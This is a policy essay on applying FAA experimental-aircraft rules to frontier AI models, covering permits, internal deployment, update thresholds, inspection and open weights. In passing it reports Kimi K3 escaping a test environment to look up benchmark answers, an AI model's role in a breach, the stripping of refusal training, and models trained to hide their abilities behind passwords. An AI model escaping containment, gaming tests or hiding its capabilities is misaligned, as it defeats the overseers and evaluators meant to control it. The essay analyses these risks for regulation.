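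Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought an earlier federal draft by Obernolte and Trahan did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described industry pushback against the draft's auditing and data-sharing requirements.

### State laws and the fate of the bill

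The strongest opposition to that draft, the nearly 300-page Great American AI Act, concerned its limits on state law. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against those limits. Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan then wrote the shorter FRONTIER Act, which would let states regulate how people deploy and use AI but bar them from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the kind this ban targets, so their future would depend on how courts interpret the word "new."

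ARI would let states go beyond the federal minimum. Anthropic would accept limits on state law only if Congress passed a rigorous federal system first. Whether federal law limits the states matters because the only American laws written specifically for frontier developers are state laws, while the White House framework and accord remain voluntary.

The bill, H.R. 9925, has moved slowly, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models during testing, after OpenAI's unreleased model took part in the breach of Hugging Face (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees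 had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The November elections may help. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) argued on December 7 that the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but would not end the patchwork of state rules.

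## Writing and enforcing the aviation rule for AI models

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act do not give frontier models an experimental status with limits. Someone creating one could start with the FAA's limits on experimental aircraft and replace each aviation term with an AI one. The middle column of this table does that, with wording invented for illustration.

| Limit in aviation | Invented equivalent for a model | Where it strains |
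|---|---|---|
| Fly only for the purpose on the certificate | Use the model only for the research or testing named in its permit | A test on real work also gets the work done |
| Stay in a test area until the aircraft has proved controllable and free of hazardous features | Run the model on isolated systems, for vetted users, until it has proved the same | A dangerous skill does not go away with testing |
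| Tell everyone on board that the aircraft is experimental | Tell every user that the model is experimental | The people harmed may never have used it |
| Do not carry people or property for hire, with some exceptions | Do not charge for access | The developer gains from using the model itself |
| Renew a research certificate every three years | Renew the permit every 90 days | A developer could keep renewing a preview |
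| Show that a major change to a certified design still complies | Get approval for updates that add dangerous skills or weaken safeguards | Updates can come weekly, and only testing shows their effects |

### Permitted uses and the test area

Some of the purposes for experimental aircraft apply easily to AI models. "Showing compliance" would mean running the evaluations needed for release, and a market survey would mean a demonstration to possible customers. But the research purpose in the eCFR includes testing "new uses for aircraft." People find new uses for a general-purpose model every day, so the same wording in an AI permit would allow almost anything.

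A stricter permit could depend on what the developer does with the model's output. Engineers who have the model fix 500 known bugs are testing it, and they are also using it for work if they put the fixes into a product instead of deleting them. But a complete ban on real work would remove useful evidence, since Anthropic relies heavily on its staff's daily experience to judge whether a model could replace researchers. The permit could instead cap the computing power used for real work, much as an applicant for an experimental aircraft certificate must estimate the hours or number of flights an experiment will take.

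The test area is harder to adapt to AI models. If the list of permitted tasks is short, a developer could try to show that a model follows instructions and stops when told to in every one. But it might never be able to show that the model has no hazardous features. Engineers can redesign an airplane that stalls dangerously, but removing a model's skill at finding software flaws would also make it less valuable to defenders. The rule would therefore need to let developers release such a model with safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

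Testing a model on a developer's own network also limits harm less reliably than testing an aircraft over empty countryside. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often give internal models fewer safeguards than public ones and more access, such as permission to change code or start training runs. A test environment can also fail to isolate a model. Constantin (2026) recalls in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3, an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

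### Users, bystanders and the warning

The closest equivalent of a passenger is a user, who can read a warning and decide not to rely on the model. But the worst harms may fall on other people. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites public accounts that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a model from DeepSeek. Warning the user would not have protected anyone, because the user was the attacker.

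The duty to warn could extend to people who buy products made with an experimental model. A company that used one to write payroll software, for example, could have to tell the employers who bought it, so that they could check the results more carefully for ordinary mistakes. The warning would not protect someone whose bank was attacked by a criminal using the model. A sensible clause would therefore let consent excuse harm only to the user's own data and systems, and rely on limits on access and use to protect everyone else.

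### Payment and internal use

A ban on payment would leave out much of what a developer gains from using its own model. According to Kwon and Casper, Amodei has said that AI writes about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. The aviation rule lets a company fly its own necessary employees and property, so a faithful translation would exempt this work.

Internal deployment can affect the public long before a release. A model that designs experiments and writes training code helps determine what its successor can do, and outsiders see the result only when the company releases the successor. A model with a hidden fault could also pass it on to its successor.

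Kwon and Casper compared four laws and proposals and found gaps in how all of them cover internal use of AI models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill, would enforce its rules only when a developer released a system externally, however capable the system was. The California and New York laws mention internal use but do not define how "extensively" a company must use a model before the duties apply. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the EU AI Act's coverage of internal use as one of the most challenging questions about that law.

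The payment clause could be rewritten to cover reliance. A developer would need more than a research permit whenever it used a model's output in its products, operations or development of another model. Ordinary testing would not trigger this requirement, but companies and inspectors would argue about borderline cases. ARI avoids that argument by counting all internal use as deployment.

### Expiry dates and weekly updates

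Three years is a reasonable term for an aircraft test program, but most frontier models don't stay at the frontier that long. A 90-day permit would make the developer decide regularly whether to apply for general release, justify more testing or stop. Renewal should require new evidence, since a developer could otherwise run a commercial service as a permanent preview. The duty to secure the weights would have to continue after the permit expired, because a thief could still use a shelved model.

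The rule must also specify when an updated model becomes a new type. The eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires a new certificate when a change needs a "substantially complete investigation of compliance." For smaller changes, the company that holds the certificate first decides whether the change is major or minor, and the FAA lets certain applicants approve minor changes before they submit the data. A regulator could give AI developers similar freedom, though Boeing's redesign of MCAS showed how dangerous it can be when a company underestimates a change.

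A rule could classify updates by how much computation they take. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a modified version of a covered model as a separate covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Such a threshold is easy to apply because developers can measure computation and estimate it in advance. But as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out, computation is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk.

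Anthropic's proposed framework would require a developer to publish a new system card if a model was "materially more capable" in one of the dangerous areas than anything the developer had deployed before, or had materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. The same test, which is based on the effects of a change, could determine when a model needs a new approval.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on October 23, 2026, shows how far the two methods can diverge. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3," meaning that Moonshot trained an existing model further. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, and K3.1 Pro solved 81%. A regulator that went by the model's name and the model it was built from would call this an update, while one concerned about hacking would want a new review.

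Small weekly updates can also add up to a large change. Suppose a regulator approves a model that solves 30% of the tasks on a hacking test and treats any rise of five percentage points as major. If each update adds one point and the developer compares it only with the previous week's version, no update counts as major, yet the model reaches 82% after a year. Comparing each update with the approved version would trigger a review at the fifth update.

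The test must also be large enough to detect the change. On 200 independent tasks, chance alone typically shifts the score of a model with a true success rate of 30% by about three points. The regulator would need a longer test or repeated runs before treating a five-point difference as real. It would also have to count changes that involve no training, such as giving the model access to email or turning off a filter.

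### One preview under three rules

A hypothetical developer offers its newest model in a limited preview to forty paying firms, where 6,000 employees use it. The developer's own engineers also use the model, with fewer safeguards, to write code for its successor. The model is better at hacking than any model on general release. Whether the model counts as experimental depends on how legislators write the rule.

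| Version of the rule | Preview for 40 firms | Writing code for the successor |
|---|---|---|
| Payment: nobody may pay to use an experimental model | Illegal until the developer stops charging or gets full approval | Allowed |
| Users: an experimental model may have up to 1,000 outside users | Allowed if each firm counts as one user, illegal if each employee does | Allowed |
| Capability: a model above a set level of hacking skill stays experimental until its safeguards pass | Allowed under limits set for the preview | Allowed under limits set for internal use |

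The payment rule has the oddest result, because the developer could make the preview legal by giving it away, even though the same people would use the same model for the same work. The developer might also offer free access in return for a later contract, which the regulator would have to treat as payment.

Capping the number of users limits how many people can make mistakes with the model, and a developer can vet 1,000 people more carefully than a million. But one employee might run hundreds of copies of the model at once, and one malicious user is enough to cause a disaster. The 40 firms may also use the model to build products for millions of customers.

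The capability rule is the only one of the three that covers the internal work. It also lets the preview continue, which makes sense if the firms are using the model to repair their own systems. But someone must test the model before its status is clear, and the result may understate what it can do. I would use a compute threshold to decide which models need testing, and capability to decide their status. Each permit would then set conditions on the number of users and on payment. The paid preview might get something like aviation's provisional certificate, while the internal work would need its own limits on what the model could access and change.

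### Registration and hidden training runs

Enforcement is easier in aviation, because aircraft are visible and registered, and nobody can turn one into a thousand by copying a file.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed national registers of frontier models. Developers would register each model before public deployment, describe its size, training and test results, and check the entry twice a year. To save work, they could group related models into families and keep full details only for the most capable. Companies that used a frontier model would have to verify that it was on the register, which would give its developer a commercial reason to comply.

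McKernon and colleagues deliberately left out licensing and safety standards, so officials could use their register to see which models exist but not to clear any for release. The register would also miss models that a company keeps to itself, because developers would only have to register a model before deploying it publicly. An experimental status would require developers to register before starting a large training run and to report significant updates much more often than twice a year.

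A regulator could probably find a large training run that someone has tried to hide. *Certified Safe*, the proposal for FAA-style approval, rates this a "shallow" problem because few data centers can train a frontier model. Cloud companies could verify their customers' identities to stop a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting a run between two orders, and inspectors could audit the largest sites. But *Certified Safe* relied on President Biden's order on AI, which required companies to report the location and capacity of large computing clusters. That order has been revoked, so a regulator would probably need new legal authority.

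Better training methods also make hidden runs smaller. If a developer can reach the same capability with a tenth of the computation, it needs fewer chips and less electricity, and more data centers can do the work. The regulator would have to lower the threshold over time, which would bring more developers and more harmless models under the rule.

### The approved version and honest tests

A regulator can identify an exact set of weights with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. In practice, changing even one number in the file changes the fingerprint, but the fingerprint does not show whether the change was trivial or dangerous. It also does not cover the instructions, tools and filters around the model, so the approval would need to record those too.

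Customers of a hosted model cannot check its fingerprint, because the weights stay on the developer's machines. *Certified Safe* warns that a developer could get one model approved and then serve another. The regulator could keep a copy of the approved model, send the same requests to it and to the hosted model, and compare the answers. That should reveal a large difference but might miss a subtle one, since the same model can answer the same request in different ways. A developer could also train a model to hide its full ability until someone enters a password. Inspectors would therefore need access to the servers as well as to the public service.

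Faked test results are another risk, which *Certified Safe* rates as "blurry" because nobody yet knows how serious it is. The regulator could repeat some of the tests without telling the developer which ones. If a developer has falsified five of 200 results, officials who repeat 20 tests chosen at random have about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. Repeating 60 raises the chance to about 84%. Repeating an automated test on a model is usually much cheaper than repeating a test flight, so an AI regulator could check a larger share. It would also need its own tests, since repeating a test cannot reveal a danger that the original was too narrow to detect.

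### Seeing inside the company

*Certified Safe* rates secret internal deployment as a "deep" problem, meaning approval regulation cannot work well without substantial progress on it. Kwon and Casper point out that a public model attracts attention from users, researchers, journalists and competitors. Outsiders see almost no sign of an internal model. The 2025 federal bill would let officials demand code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

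Regular reports would make the rule easier to enforce. ARI would have developers file quarterly reports on automated research and report any major change within four business days. The quarterly reports would include the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and how often people check the results. Inspectors can check such figures against a company's records much more easily than they can check a general statement that staff supervise the model.

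A stronger measure would be to station permanent inspectors at AI developers, as the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants. Kwon and Casper contrast that practice with how little governments see of internal AI use. Stationing six inspectors at each of ten developers would take only 60 people, plus specialists to support them. The inspectors could check which models have access to which systems and what the computing power is used for. Their work would still be difficult because an internal model may change continuously, with no fixed version, and may depend on several other models.

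Employees often know what an inspector would miss. Volkswagen's emissions cheating involved 11 million vehicles, and the company gave regulators technical-sounding explanations until August 2015, when an employee ignored supervisors' instructions and told regulators about the cheating software. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a "right to warn" about AI safety. Anthropic's framework would require anonymous internal reporting channels and prohibit both retaliation and contracts that stop people from reporting. California already protects some employees who report, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's law.

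Whistleblowers can only report a violation if they recognize it. An engineer may not know whether using an unreleased model to write training code breaks a vague rule about research. If the permit set a limit on computing power, the engineer would know that using twice that amount broke the rule. Protecting whistleblowers may not be enough, since investigators found no evidence that the Boeing employees who knew of the test pilot's slow response to an MCAS failure had told the FAA. A duty to report serious safety findings would make it harder to justify withholding them.

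### Penalties and grounding

Fines need to scale with a developer's revenue. For a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the FAA's $75,000 maximum is trivial, and California's $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue. Even the FRONTIER Act's $10 million a day would be less than a fifth of the developer's daily revenue. Anthropic proposes scaling penalties with global revenue, and McKernon and colleagues propose a percentage of turnover. ARI proposes penalizing knowingly false filings but protecting companies that correct their own mistakes in good faith, which would give staff a reason to report errors early.

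Withdrawing permission is a stronger threat than a fine, since a developer may be able to pay a fine but not withstand a long absence from the market. The regulator can order a hosted model offline within hours, but customers may not be able to replace it that fast. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the food delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, although it could move most other uses almost immediately. The regulator should therefore be able to order a developer to disable a dangerous feature or exclude certain users without having to shut down the whole model every time. Inspectors would need access to the developer's machines and records to enforce an order against internal use.

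### Open weights

None of these powers can retrieve published weights, which people may have copied to private machines in many countries. The FAA has a register of aircraft owners and can tell them to stop flying a defective aircraft, but nobody has a complete list of the people who hold a downloaded model.

Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services on October 23 and promised to publish the full weights by November 4. Under that schedule, regulators had at most 12 days to act while Moonshot could still withdraw the model. A certification rule would have to treat publishing the weights as a separate and stricter step, even for a model already on general release.

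Refusal training offers little protection after that step. The House report describes a test of the newest open model from another Chinese company, Zhipu. For about $4,400, the testers cut the share of harmful requests the model refused from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. A regulator should therefore judge an open model by what it can do without its safeguards.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable protection because users can't simply switch the missing skills back on, though someone with suitable data could try to train them back in. Constantin reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before releasing K3.1 Pro. The released model still solved 81% of the tasks in the company's hacking test, more than twice K3's score. A version trained without those cuts solved 90.5%.

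A strict rule would reduce the benefits of open weights. Researchers can examine an open model directly, and a company can run it without sending private data to the developer. Airbnb, for example, runs customized versions of Alibaba's open Qwen models on American infrastructure in a customer support assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. A rule based on dangerous capabilities would not restrict most such models.

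### Models from abroad

An experimental aircraft needs permission to enter another country's airspace, but people can download a foreign model without any official seeing it. The House committees' November 2026 report found that American companies' use of Chinese models is widespread and hard to track, partly because downloading a model requires no commercial relationship with its developer. DoorDash had authorized 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built the main model in Cursor, its popular programming tool, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer recognized the Moonshot model. The committees do not appear to accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

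The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee compare these models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace that equipment. A model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. But the comparison probably exaggerates the cost of removal in many cases, since DoorDash said it could quickly move most of its uses to other models. The report makes a stronger case that nobody knows where the models are than that most of their current uses are dangerous.

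Foreign open models also weaken a domestic restriction. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by September an American developer reported that Zhipu's open model could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level. The restriction was still worthwhile because it gave defenders about five months, enough time to fix many serious flaws, but no American certificate could have extended that period.

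### How much a regulator could control

The small number of frontier developers is the best reason to think enforcement is possible. The FAA oversees far more aircraft owners than an AI agency would have developers to oversee, and large training runs need buildings, chips and electricity that are hard to hide. These facts help most with enforcing the rule on development in the United States, and much less once people other than the developer have a model's weights.

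Cloud companies could provide some control even then. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, the numbers in its weights. At half a byte each, they would take up about 1.5 terabytes, nearly 100 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Many people who wanted to run such a model would have to rent machines. A law could forbid American cloud companies to host uncleared models above a certain capability, which would stop most open commercial use. Criminals could still rent from a foreign provider, use stolen access or choose a smaller model.

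Buyers also have power. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House committees made 12 recommendations, including a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" (a list of the AI components in a product). The committees also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The records would be useful for models from any country, because a company that learned of a dangerous fault in a model could check whether its own products were affected. A ban by country is cruder than certification, because it would exclude even a Chinese model that passed every test while still allowing untested American models.

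In aviation, countries recognize one another's aircraft approvals, which depends on international minimum standards that AI lacks. Other countries could learn little about a model's hacking ability from a Chinese approval, for example. Countries with capable testing institutes could start by agreeing on how to measure a few severe dangers and accepting one another's results. They would also need a common rule for published weights, because if one country allowed a dangerous release, the model would be available in all the others.
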